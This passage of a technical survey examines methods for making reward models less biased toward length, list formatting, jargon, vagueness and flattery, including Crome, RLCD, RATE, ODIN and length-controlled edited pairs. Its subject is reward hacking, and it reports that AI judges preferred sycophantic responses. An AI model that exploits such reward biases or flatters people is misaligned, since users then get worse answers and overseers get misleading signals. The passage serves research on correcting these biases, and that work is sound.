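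These rates are invented, and Srivastava and colleagues don't report how many wrong labels survived. Verification removes some failed edits before filtering. The errors can't have been overwhelming, since the resulting reward models did well on other tests and lost only about half a point of accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. But the risk applies to any method that selects for surprise, including the rule of keeping ties with the largest score gaps, because a paraphrase that accidentally changed the meaning would produce a large gap.

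Dropping the pairs on which the baseline is most confidently wrong wouldn't solve this, because it would also remove the worst cases of reward hacking. Having people read a sample would be more useful. If the error rate is near 14 percent, they could estimate it to within about five percentage points by reading 200 randomly chosen surviving pairs.

Crome then trains on everything together in a single pass. The original comparisons make up only about 29 percent of the mixture.

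### Results on RewardBench

RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with a plain reward model, trained only on the original pairs, and with RRM, Liu and colleagues' method, which uses responses from other prompts. They trained both Bradley-Terry models, which score each response separately, and pairwise models, which take both responses as input and predict which is better. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over the benchmark's four categories, followed by accuracy on Chat-Hard alone.

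| Base model and type | Average: plain | RRM | Crome | Chat-Hard: plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 | 52.9 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 46.3 | 59.7 | 58.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 33.3 | 43.8 | 50.0 |
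| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | 38.3 | 49.3 | 53.6 |

Crome has the best average in all six settings. The amount of data alone doesn't explain its lead, because training RRM on 50 percent more examples left RRM's average almost unchanged.

Crome's lead over RRM comes largely from the Safety category, where it is ahead by 6 to 12 points. Without Safety, Crome would trail RRM by almost a point in two settings, the Bradley-Terry version of Gemma-2-9B and the pairwise version of Qwen. Part of the Safety lead may reflect a gap in the UltraFeedback training data. When the team trained on 20,000 prompts from the Skywork collection instead, the plain model was already much better at Safety, and Crome's lead over RRM there shrank to 1.2 points.

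On Chat-Hard, RRM is ahead in three of the six settings. The 3.3-point gap for Gemma-2-9B is probably real, because the results varied by less than one point between training runs. The Qwen figures come from single runs, and the smaller gap of one point could be due to chance.

RRM's training pairs may explain its advantage. Chat-Hard includes pairs in which the losing response is a good answer to a slightly different instruction. RRM trains on responses that belong to other prompts, which directly trains it to detect such mismatches, while Crome's quality edits always begin with an answer to the right question. Results on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, fit this explanation. Crome scored 31.9 percent on following precise instructions, below both the plain model (33.8) and RRM (37.5). This can't be the whole explanation, because Crome does better on Chat-Hard in the other three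 settings. It also scored below both models on mathematics in RewardBench 2, where a mismatched instruction is less likely to be the problem.

The average gain over RRM was smaller with a weaker editor model. When Gemma-3-27B listed the attributes and made the edits, the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model averaged 85.2 percent, about halfway between RRM and the version that used Gemini. On Chat-Hard, however, it scored 68.8, below RRM's 72.0 in the same comparison.

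Crome also did better than the models that edited its data. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 85.0 percent of the RewardBench pairs right when judging them directly, and Gemma-3-27B got 83.0 percent. In each case, the reward model trained on that model's edits scored at least two points higher. This would make sense if it is easier to damage a response than to detect the damage.

### Corrupting the prompt instead of the answer

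A developer can also make a response worse with simple rules, such as a script that deletes a word or swaps two letters. reWordBench, a test of how reward models handle altered text, uses several such scripts. They take almost no compute, and the developer knows exactly which characters changed, but not how the change affected quality. The deleted word could be "not", which reverses a claim, or "very", which hardly matters.

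Another approach is to change the prompt instead of editing the response. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, gave a language model two versions of each prompt, one with a short bracketed phrase asking for a harmless response and one with a phrase asking for a harmful response. They automatically labelled the response to the first version as preferred.

The usual alternative at the time was to sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a language model which was better. Such responses are often too similar to tell which is better. In one example, a user wanted to make a damaging claim about someone. Both responses sampled this way helped the user, and the labelling model gave one of them a 58 percent chance of being better. With the contrasting prompts, one response warned that the claim was probably false and could do serious harm, and the other encouraged the user to go ahead.

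Contrasting prompts make the labels more accurate, but they also make the two responses easier to tell apart. Training usually benefits from pairs near the boundary between good and bad, and these prompts produce fewer of them. Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off is worthwhile when no human is available to label the close cases correctly.

They tested the idea by training LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, on three tasks. Human raters compared the resulting policies on a scale where equal policies would each average 4.5. When LLaMA-7B also produced the training pairs, the policy trained on contrasting prompts beat the one trained on model-labelled samples by 5.9 to 3.1 for helpfulness. When the larger LLaMA-30B produced the pairs, the two were nearly tied, at 4.51 to 4.49. Exaggerating the contrast evidently helps less when the labelling model is better, so these gains may not carry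 over to the much stronger models that developers now use as judges.

The two prompts have to be nearly identical apart from the attribute. If the harmful prompt were also longer or ruder, the responses might reflect those differences too. Yang and colleagues suggest prioritizing this similarity over making the contrast as strong as possible. Even with similar prompts, the model writes each response from scratch, so the two responses can differ in length, structure and content in ways that editing one sentence would not allow.

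*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) changes the instruction. A language model reads an instruction and a normal response to it, writes a related instruction with a different meaning, and answers the new one as well as it can. That answer is used as the losing response to the original instruction. For "How long does sunlight take to reach Earth?", the altered instruction might be "How far does sunlight travel to reach Earth?" The answer "about 150 million kilometres" is true, clear and concise, but it doesn't answer the original question.

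This makes a good hard negative because the response's only obvious flaw is its irrelevance. It also resembles the cases on which RRM beat Crome. But the two instructions may be too similar. If the altered question asked how many minutes sunlight takes to reach us, a good answer to it would also answer the original well, and the label would be wrong.

### Rewriting a response twice

With contrasting prompts, the same model writes both responses under nearly the same conditions. In most of Crome's edited pairs, one response is untouched and the editor model has revised the other. If the editor model also corrects typing errors, the two responses differ in spelling as well as in the attribute the developer wanted to change.

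Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, dealt with this problem while measuring how strongly reward models respond to attributes such as sentiment. They rewrite a response to change the attribute and then rewrite the result to change it back. The original drops out, and the comparison is between the two rewrites. For a response $y$ that starts out positive, the estimated effect of positive sentiment is

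$$\delta = R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ is a rewrite of $y$ with negative ($w=0$) or positive ($w=1$) sentiment. Averaging $\delta$ over many responses gives the effect of the attribute.

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for positive sentiment and 0.5 for correct spelling. The editor model rewrites a positive film review to make it negative, and also corrects its typing errors. Subtracting the rewrite's score from the original's gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, which underestimates the effect of sentiment. If the misspelled original was negative and the rewrite is positive, the difference is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, which overestimates it. Rewriting the rewrite back to the original sentiment and comparing the two rewrites gives 1 in both cases, because both are spelled correctly.

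The method doesn't require the editor model to make identical side changes every time. Write the reward as $R_W + R_\xi$, where $R_W$ depends on the attribute and on whatever the editor never touches, and $R_\xi$ depends on the side changes $\xi$. Then

$$\delta = \big[R_W(1) - R_W(0)\big] + \big[R_\xi(\xi_2) - R_\xi(\xi_1)\big],$$

with $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ as the side features after one and two rewrites. If both come from the same distribution, the last bracket averages to zero. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is then unbiased. Their proof assumes that side changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the attribute.

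Their data show why the correction matters. They changed the sentiment of responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and then changed it back. The scores from ArmoRM, an open reward model, still shifted, so the rewriting had changed something besides sentiment that affected the scores.

RATE is a method for measurement and doesn't produce training data, but a developer could build pairs the same way. The editor model would change "eight minutes" to "eighty minutes", then correct it, and the developer would label the corrected rewrite as better than the false one. Both responses would have the editor's style. This needs a second call to the editor model, and the correction has to succeed. The model may fail to restore an obscure date that it has just replaced with a false one, unless the second prompt includes the original.

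Some attributes also violate the assumption about direction. Making an answer less complete shortens it and restoring the missing facts lengthens it, so the versions still differ in length no matter how many times the editor model rewrites the text.

Crome also reduces the problem by labelling the edited version as worse in its five degraded pairs and better in its five upgraded pairs. Before verification and filtering, a trace that the editor model leaves in all its edits therefore doesn't predict the label. Those steps can upset the balance if they remove more pairs of one kind than the other.

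### Stored responses and fresh ones

The methods also differ in where their responses come from:

| Method | Better response | Worse response |
|---|---|---|
| Crome | Stored response, or an upgrade of one | Degraded version, or the stored response before its upgrade |
| RRM | Stored response to this prompt | Stored response to another prompt |
| RLCD | Fresh sample from the favourable prompt | Fresh sample from the unfavourable prompt |
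| Altered instruction | Newly generated response | Newly generated answer to a different question |

Only RLCD, in its smaller run, takes both responses from the model it later trains. Even there, Yang and colleagues generate the pairs once, before reinforcement learning begins. Neither RLCD nor Crome collects new responses to train the reward model as the policy changes. When Srivastava and colleagues used Crome to guide three rounds of DPO, they sampled four responses per prompt from the policy in each round. The reward model scored those responses but didn't train on them.

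An edited response usually stays close to its source, which limits how well edited pairs can adapt a reward model to its policy. For example, if the policy has started to apologize in every answer and the stored responses rarely do, editing the stored responses will probably teach the reward model nothing about apologies.

Fresh samples would help, but degrading them isn't enough. If the editor model only falsifies a date in an apologetic response, the apology stays in both versions, and the reward model keeps overrating it. An upgraded version that removes the apology would correct this. Crome might produce one, because the model that lists the attributes is given both responses and could identify the wasted words. It can only identify habits that appear in those responses, so there is good reason to keep them current.

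The editing cost is low enough that a developer could repeat this every few rounds, although each new reward model would take another 10 to 16 hours to train on Crome's hardware. Fresh samples also aren't labelled as chosen or rejected. If the developer used the current reward model's scores to choose which ones to degrade, they would select the responses that the model overrates, which most need upgrading. Editing every sample in both directions avoids that choice but doubles the number of edits.

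## Padding and length-controlled pairs against the preference for long answers

Length is the easiest spurious feature to measure, since a script can count words, but it is one of the hardest to edit without changing anything else. Cutting an answer in half, for example, will probably remove some of its content too.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small policies with no reward except closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56 percent of the time. A policy trained with a reward model got 58 percent. Picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model got only 48 percent, although those answers were even longer. So training for length had changed more than the word count. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL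 penalty kept the policy from merely repeating itself, so it reached the target length by writing more descriptive answers.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues identify two factors that decide which response wins a comparison. These are desirability, which includes correctness and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the response, which depends on length. In their experiments with language models as judges, length affected the verdict through information mass. How much information people want depends on the question, and *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* argues that earlier remedies for length bias lost accuracy by ignoring this.

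The scores of ordinary reward models seem to depend little on the question, though. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, trained six models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on the OpenAssistant collection of annotated conversations. When the team replaced each test question with an unrelated one, the models still picked the same response 85 to 90 percent of the time. Their accuracy on the real questions was 56 to 64 percent, while always picking the longer response would have scored 59.8 percent. Some of this consistency may be unrelated to length, since a fluent answer looks better than a garbled one under any question. But the scores also rose almost linearly with response length, whichever question was used.

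### Padding and balancing

Padded negatives are the easiest countermeasure to implement, but too many of them teach the reward model to prefer short answers. The longer answer is never the better one in these pairs, so the model has to learn from the original comparisons when a longer answer is better.

Length balancing removes pairs instead of adding them. Singhal and colleagues grouped comparisons by the difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens. For example, if winners were 20 tokens longer more often than they were 20 tokens shorter, the team discarded the surplus at random. This needs no editor model and changes no labels, but it shrinks the dataset. When the longer response wins a share $p$ of the comparisons, balancing removes at least a share $2p-1$ of them. That minimum is 11 percent for WebGPT and 26 percent for RLCD, the dataset Yang and colleagues made with contrasting prompts.

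The correlations below are between length and reward among eight responses to the same prompt. Stack contains technical questions, with upvotes as the labels.

| Dataset | Accuracy of always picking the longer response | Reward model accuracy: before | After balancing | Length correlation: before | After balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
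| RLCD | 63.1% | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

A reward model normally loses some accuracy when it stops relying on length, but on WebGPT the balanced model did barely better than chance, so it had learned little else to judge answers by. The results were more encouraging on Stack, where a policy trained against the balanced model wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and simulated annotators preferred its answers to the standard policy's 57 percent of the time.

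On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues recorded how far the model scored each preferred answer above the rejected one over several passes through the training data. For most pairs, the gap stayed near zero. The few pairs with large gaps, including those in the wrong direction, were mostly ones in which the model had favored the longer answer. A small number of easy examples can therefore dominate what the model learns. Leakage, in Moya and colleagues' sense, may also contribute, because equalizing lengths doesn't remove other features that tend to come with long answers.

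Singhal and colleagues had more success on WebGPT with pairs that don't target length. They used responses to other prompts as the rejected responses, which halved the length correlation without reducing accuracy. Liu and colleagues later extended this approach.

### Editing length and content separately

Balancing can only select from existing comparisons. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, generate the missing ones by changing a response's length while keeping its content, or its content while keeping its length.

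They first sort responses into five bins, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens, and treat responses in the same bin as equally long. This measure is coarse, since responses of 100 and 200 tokens count as equal but responses of 97 and 99 tokens don't.

From a collection of 699,000 comparisons, Kim and colleagues kept those in which the preferred response was longer and fell into a different bin, dropped the most extreme differences, and sampled 50,000. GPT-4o-mini then made two kinds of edits:

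- About 474,000 edits changed the length and were supposed to keep the content. The editor model added or removed filler, redundant phrases and repeated sentences, paraphrased or summarized, or changed the format or tone.
- About 471,000 edits kept the length and changed the content. The editor model removed details, elaborated on a point, substituted facts, or turned figurative language into literal statements and vice versa.

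The paper's sample edits start from a short response about a musician's albums. The padded versions follow the instructions, but the edits to content are more erratic. The elaborated version adds the names of two songs, which probably makes it better. The edit that should only have changed the style of expression also changes the musician's status from active to retired. Edits of this kind can make a response better or worse, so the type of edit doesn't determine which version should be preferred.

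To check the edits, Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether two responses had the same content. They took its training labels from the instructions given to the editor model, then used the classifier to judge those same edits. More than 98 percent passed, but this isn't much evidence that the edits worked. If summaries often lost a detail, the classifier would have learned to label them as having the same content anyway.

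The next step is the preference-flip test, in which a reference reward model scores the original pair without seeing the old label. The higher-scoring response is $A$ and the other is $B$. The test compares $B$ with each length-edited version of $A$, and $A$ with each length-edited version of $B$. If more than half of these comparisons reverse the original choice, the pair counts as length-biased. Of 49,861 pairs, 23,651 (47.43 percent) were length-biased. The sample contained only pairs whose preferred response was longer, so the share in ordinary preference data could be quite different.

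Editing both responses keeps a pair from being flagged just because the reference model scores GPT-4o-mini's wording higher. If it did, edited versions of $B$ would beat $A$, but edited versions of $A$ would still beat $B$. Only half of the comparisons would flip, which isn't enough to flag the pair.

For the flagged pairs, Kim and colleagues kept the 198,778 length edits that had caused a flip and added 213,699 edits to content. After removing duplicates, they had 412,286 triplets, each with a prompt, a winner and a loser. They trained on these with the loss

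$$\max\big(0,\; 0.5 - r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is zero once the winner leads by half a point. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, it doesn't keep pushing the scores apart after that. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with Bradley-Terry here, since the model may be a poor fit for data in which one response of a pair is an edit of the other.

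### How shortening an answer can produce a wrong label

When a length edit flips the reference model's choice, Kim and colleagues switch the label to the other response without human review. They assume that a choice between two equally long responses reflects their content. This holds only if the edit preserves everything that matters, the bins match the lengths closely enough, and the reference model can judge content.

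Suppose that someone asks, "Can I cook dried red kidney beans in a slow cooker?"

| Version | Response |
|---|---|
| $A$ | Yes, but soak them overnight and boil them hard in fresh water for at least ten minutes first. Raw kidney beans contain a toxin, and a slow cooker may not get hot enough to destroy it. |
| $B$ | Tinned beans are easier because they are already cooked. |
| $A$, shortened | Yes, soak them overnight and then cook them until they are soft. |

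$A$ is better because it answers the question and includes the boiling step. The shortened version is fluent and much closer to $B$ in length, but following it could make someone ill. A good reference model would rank $B$ above the shortened version.

Suppose each response has five edited versions, and every shortened version of $A$ drops the boiling step. That makes five flips out of ten, one too few to flag the pair. Now suppose one padded version of $B$ has 80 tokens. $A$ has about 45, so the two are in the same bin, and a reference model biased toward long answers picks the padded one. With this sixth flip, the test flags the pair as length-biased, although $A$ had won because it included the boiling step.

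The revised label favours the remark about tinned beans. That label is wrong for the original pair and worse for the padded version, where it rewards the padding. It happens to be right for the shortened versions of $A$, but those pairs train the reward model to detect a missing safety step and contain no information about length.

Most flagged pairs were less close, with about 8.4 flips each out of nine or ten comparisons. But a high count doesn't prove that the label is correct. If the editor model made $A$ shorter than $B$ and $B$ longer than $A$, a reference model that only counted words would flip every time, always to the longer response. A developer could catch some of these errors by listing the facts in the original and rejecting any shortened version that omits one, and by requiring lengths within a few tokens of each other.

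Kim and colleagues name OpenLLaMA-3B as the reference model and elsewhere describe it as an unaligned base model. If it had no training on preferences, its choices between responses of equal length would be close to arbitrary.

### What the retrained reward models learned

Kim and colleagues retrained an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model on the 412,286 triplets. They measured its length bias on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, using only pairs in which people preferred the response that was at least two bins shorter than the other. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over three runs.

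| Reward model | Shorter response preferred | RewardBench average | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 24.9 | 48.6 | 71.8 | 33.4 |
| Retrained in full | 49.3 | 50.6 | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| Retrained through small added adapters | 24.8 | 49.7 | 73.2 | 33.2 |
| Base model trained on the same triplets | 50.8 | 48.6 | 46.6 | 50.4 |

The existing model chose the longer response in three quarters of the Chatbot Arena pairs, while the fully retrained one did so in about half and no longer had a strong preference for length. Training only the adapters on the same data left that preference in place, so the data's effect can depend heavily on how much of the network is trained.

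An accuracy of 49.3 percent is also about what a model would get by scoring responses at random, and the RewardBench results don't rule this out. Accuracy on Chat fell from 71.8 percent to about chance, Safety rose from well below chance to slightly above it, and the other two categories ended near 50 percent. Kim and colleagues describe the new scores as more balanced across categories, but random scoring would also give similar accuracy in every category.

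The rise in Safety is weak evidence of better judgement, because *RewardBench* (2024) uses correct responses that are about as long as the wrong ones or shorter. A model that strongly prefers long responses can therefore score below 50 percent, and losing that preference alone would bring its score back up. Small reward models can do much better than chance on this benchmark, as Srivastava and colleagues' plain 2-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model did.

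On RewardBench 2, where the model has to find the best of four responses, the paper gives an average of 25.0 percent for the existing model and 27.6 percent for the retrained one. But the existing model's five category scores average 29.3 percent, so if those scores are right, retraining lowered the average.

The retrained model probably isn't scoring at random, since policies trained against it did better in comparisons that control for length. Its accuracy on pairs in which people preferred the longer response would help test this. A model that had learned to judge content would score above 50 percent both on those pairs and on pairs in which people preferred the shorter response.

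### Asking for a length in the prompt

In response-conditioned training, Cai and colleagues pair one response with two prompts and train the reward model to identify which prompt the response fits better. This avoids rewriting responses for training.

Take the one-sentence answer about sunlight reaching Earth in eight minutes. If people preferred this answer, the developer adds a length requirement that it breaks, such as "Use at least 200 words". The answer should then score higher under the original question. For a response that people rejected, the developer adds a requirement that it meets, and the response should score higher under the new prompt. With $x$ as the original prompt and $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the versions with a requirement, the two labels are

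$$r(x, y_w) > r(x_1, y_w), \qquad r(x_2, y_l) > r(x, y_l).$$

A script can count the words, so neither label depends on an editor model preserving the meaning. But the second label is partly a convention, because asking for a short answer doesn't make a poor one more useful.

The method needs both kinds of pair. Training on only the first kind would teach the reward model to lower the score for any length requirement, and training on only the second would teach it to raise the score. In the team's experiments, leaving out either kind returned accuracy on quality to about its starting level.

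It is less obvious why this should reduce a general preference for long answers. Suppose that the score is

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w\,L(y) + v\,m(x,y),$$

where $q$ is quality, $L$ is length, and $m$ is $1$ if the response meets a length requirement, $-1$ if it breaks one and $0$ if there is none. If the requirement doesn't affect $q$, the score gap is $v$ in both kinds of pair. The term $wL(y)$ cancels because the response is the same on both sides. Training raises $v$, so the model follows length instructions better, but nothing in these pairs pushes $w$ towards zero. Any reduction in length bias has to come from the way a large network reorganizes what it has learned, which this formula doesn't capture.

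The experiments suggest that such a reduction happens. For a fairer test, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the better response longer and once with the worse response longer. Most ordinary reward models scored no more than 60 percent on these pairs. At the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, they reported that response-conditioned training beat both ODIN and the use of responses to other prompts, across model families and sizes.

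### Separating length inside the model

*ODIN* (2024) leaves the training data alone and changes the reward model. The final layer produces two scores for each response, $r^Q$ for quality and $r^L$ for length, and their sum has to fit the human comparisons. An additional loss,

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L),$$

pushes the correlation $\rho$ between the quality score and length towards zero and the correlation between the length score and length towards one. Another term makes the weights of the two outputs orthogonal, so that they draw on different directions in the network's internal representation. During reinforcement learning, the developer discards $r^L$ and uses only $r^Q$.

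With a 7-billion-parameter model and the OpenAssistant data, the correlation between score and length fell to −0.03. Accuracy dropped only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent, even though the preferred response was longer in 66 percent of the test pairs. This looks like a nearly free improvement, but the paper also splits the test pairs by which response was longer:

| Reward model | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter | Mean of the two |
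|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 63.1% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 63.9% |

ODIN gained about six points on pairs with a shorter winner and lost more than four on the other pairs. Its average barely changed, so the model became less biased without getting much better at recognizing quality. It still got most of the pairs with a shorter winner wrong, even though its scores had almost no correlation with length.

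One possible reason is that correlation misses some kinds of length preference. A score that peaks at medium length can have zero correlation with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found something like this in best-of-n sampling, where ODIN shifted the choices more towards medium-length responses than short ones. In the same paper, reward rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens and followed a different pattern beyond that.

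Cai and colleagues object that separating quality from length isn't always reasonable, because length is sometimes part of what the user asked for. Edited pairs can in principle account for this by labeling the longer answer as better when the extra words are useful. However, ODIN doesn't create labels, so it can't introduce wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues also rebuilt ODIN on their 3-billion-parameter model. The rebuilt version scored 46.3 percent on the Chatbot Arena pairs and 49.6 percent on RewardBench, close to their own retrained model on both. Every model in the comparison scored near chance on RewardBench, so these figures are weak evidence about which method is better.

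More recent work on larger reward models has mostly followed ODIN in changing the model rather than the data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested its method on two 8-billion-parameter models. The resulting policies had the best length-controlled win rate, although a competing method had a higher raw win rate. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects the reward model during scoring, both for length and for features such as paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type. Kim and colleagues' experiments went no higher than 3 billion parameters and started with a model near chance on RewardBench, so it is still unclear how much accuracy an already accurate reward model would lose by training on their pairs.

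## Flattery, jargon, vagueness and list formatting

In a study published at ICLR 2026, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined length and four features that are harder to count: list formatting (which they call structure), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They started from accurate reward models and retrained them on edited pairs, which barely changed average RewardBench scores. Retraining brought the models closer to human judgement on some of these features and possibly further away on others.

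### Five features and a hundred test pairs for each

The examples below come from edited answers to a question about the health benefits of exercise.

| Feature | What the edit adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More words | A sentence on heart health, strength and stress grows to several lines and picks up a recommended duration on the way |
| Structure | List formatting | Three benefits in one sentence become three numbered points |
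| Jargon | Needless technical terms | Healthy blood pressure becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis" |
| Sycophancy | Praise and agreement | "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" |
| Vagueness | Many broad claims in place of a few specific ones | Less visceral fat and a lower risk of diabetes become help "with weight" |

The team used 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena for length, structure and jargon. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion a response could agree with, such as one asking whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, where a good answer has to be specific.

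GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The two rewrites form the test pair, as in RATE. (The prompt printed for removing list formatting is the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but if the team really used it, many structure pairs compare one list with another.)

Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. Crowd workers in the United States and Britain judged the pairs for four of the features. The vagueness questions needed expertise, so the authors judged those pairs, although they knew the study's aims.

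### Skew and miscalibration

Let $m_i = 1$ if the reward model scores the edited version of pair $i$ higher, and $h_i = 1$ if most of the human judges prefer it. Otherwise each is 0. The study's two measures are

$$\text{skew} = \frac1N \sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac1N \sum_i |m_i - h_i|.$$

Skew is how often the model picks the edited version, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. A model can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated. If the model and the human majority each pick the flattering version in half of the pairs, but in opposite halves, miscalibration is 100 percent.

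Before retraining, the four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs on average. The figure was over 50 percent for vagueness and jargon, 40.6 percent for sycophancy and 12.6 percent for structure. On jargon, the models picked the technical version 47.5 percent of the time, while people picked it 20.9 percent of the time. Unrelated choices at those rates would conflict on about 49 percent of pairs, so the models' choices seem to have had no relation to when people preferred technical language.

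The human verdicts are less reliable than these percentages suggest. The agreement rates in the paper's appendix imply that the three judges were unanimous on only 19 of the 85 sycophancy pairs that remained after the team dropped ties and split votes. Random voting would produce about 21 unanimous verdicts. So people were close to evenly divided on nearly all of these pairs, and three different judges might have reversed many of the verdicts. Unanimity was also low for length (14 of 89 pairs) but higher for vagueness (56 of 98).

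Asking a language model instead wouldn't have helped. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded, preferred the flattering version 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

### Adding the feature to the losing response

To make training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues searched the Skywork collection for comparisons in which neither response showed the feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to show it, and kept the original chosen response as the preferred one. They made 500 such pairs for sycophancy and 750 or 1,000 for each of the other features. For structure and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data close to its usual mix.

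This makes the label fairly reliable, because the rejected response was already worse and adding jargon will rarely make it better than the chosen one. But the two responses differ in quality as well as in jargon, which weakens the training signal about jargon. Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one and gives a bonus of 0.5 for jargon. After the edit, the chosen response still leads by 1.5 points, so the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of only $\sigma(-1.5) \approx 0.18$. The model can also reduce the loss by giving more weight to the difference in quality, without changing its bonus for jargon.

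If the developer added jargon to a copy of the chosen response and labelled the copy as the loser, the copy would score 0.5 higher and the push would be $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$. That is more than three times as strong, and it would act only on the jargon. However, the label would be wrong whenever the technical terms suited the reader.

In both designs, the feature appears only in losing responses, so, as with padded negatives, the training signal continues after the reward model's bonus for the feature reaches zero. Because GPT-4o edited only the losing responses, the reward model could also partly be learning to penalize traces of the editing.

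The team trained only small adapters in each network. Kim and colleagues found that this did not reduce length bias in their model, but here it moved the skew by as much as 30 points. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with the 95 percent interval for the change in miscalibration.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | Interval |
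|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy and from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure. Some of the gains may also not generalize, because the team used the same rewriting prompts for the training and test pairs, and a model could learn to penalize GPT-4o's particular way of being vague rather than vagueness in general.

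Pooling 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness worked about as well as treating the features one at a time, and lowered the RewardBench score by roughly 0.9 percent. The team left sycophancy and structure out of this mixture.

### Did the models overcorrect?

Bharadwaj and colleagues explain the two increases as overcorrection. Before retraining, the models picked lists about as often as people did, and flattering responses less often. Training them to pick both less often then moved their choices further from people's.

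For structure, always putting the list on the losing side was bound to do some harm. The models had chosen the list in about 90 percent of pairs, matching the human rate. Retraining lowered their rate by 10 points, so they had to disagree with humans on at least 10 percent of pairs.

The case for sycophancy is much weaker. Skew moved further below the human rate, as the explanation requires, but the interval for miscalibration runs from a clear improvement to a serious decline. With human verdicts this close to coin tosses, a rise of 3.8 points could easily be noise. The scores before and after come from the same pairs, so a paired comparison might be more precise than these intervals, which assume separate samples.

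"Overcorrected" here means that a reward model favors a feature less often than crowd workers did. That seems a reasonable standard for lists, but a developer who regards flattery as a flaw may welcome a reward model that favors it less often than crowd workers do. The training data labels flattering responses as worse, while the test counts the human majority's preference as correct, so a reward model that learned the training labels well can look overcorrected on the test.

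The jargon result counts as a success but has a similar limit. After retraining, the models chose jargon less often, but there is no sign that they learned when it is appropriate. They picked the technical version about 22 percent of the time, almost exactly the human rate, yet still disagreed with people on about a third of the pairs. Picking the technical version at random 22 percent of the time would produce the same level of disagreement, and a model that always rejected the jargon would disagree on only 21 percent of the pairs.

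Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) also found overcorrection in *One Bias After Another*. They tested five reward models on school mathematics, using correct answers averaging 171 words, wordier correct answers averaging 477, and wrong answers. Several of the newer models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for length, chose the correct answer less often when it was wordy, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer.

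A fixed set of test pairs can't fully establish whether a fix for a reward model's bias has worked. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a real fix, a fix that makes another bias more rewarding to exploit, and a fix that lowers true quality can all produce the same scores on such a set. Telling them apart requires responses from a policy optimized against the corrected reward model. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed came with enough evidence to distinguish the three.

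### Flattering words and false beliefs

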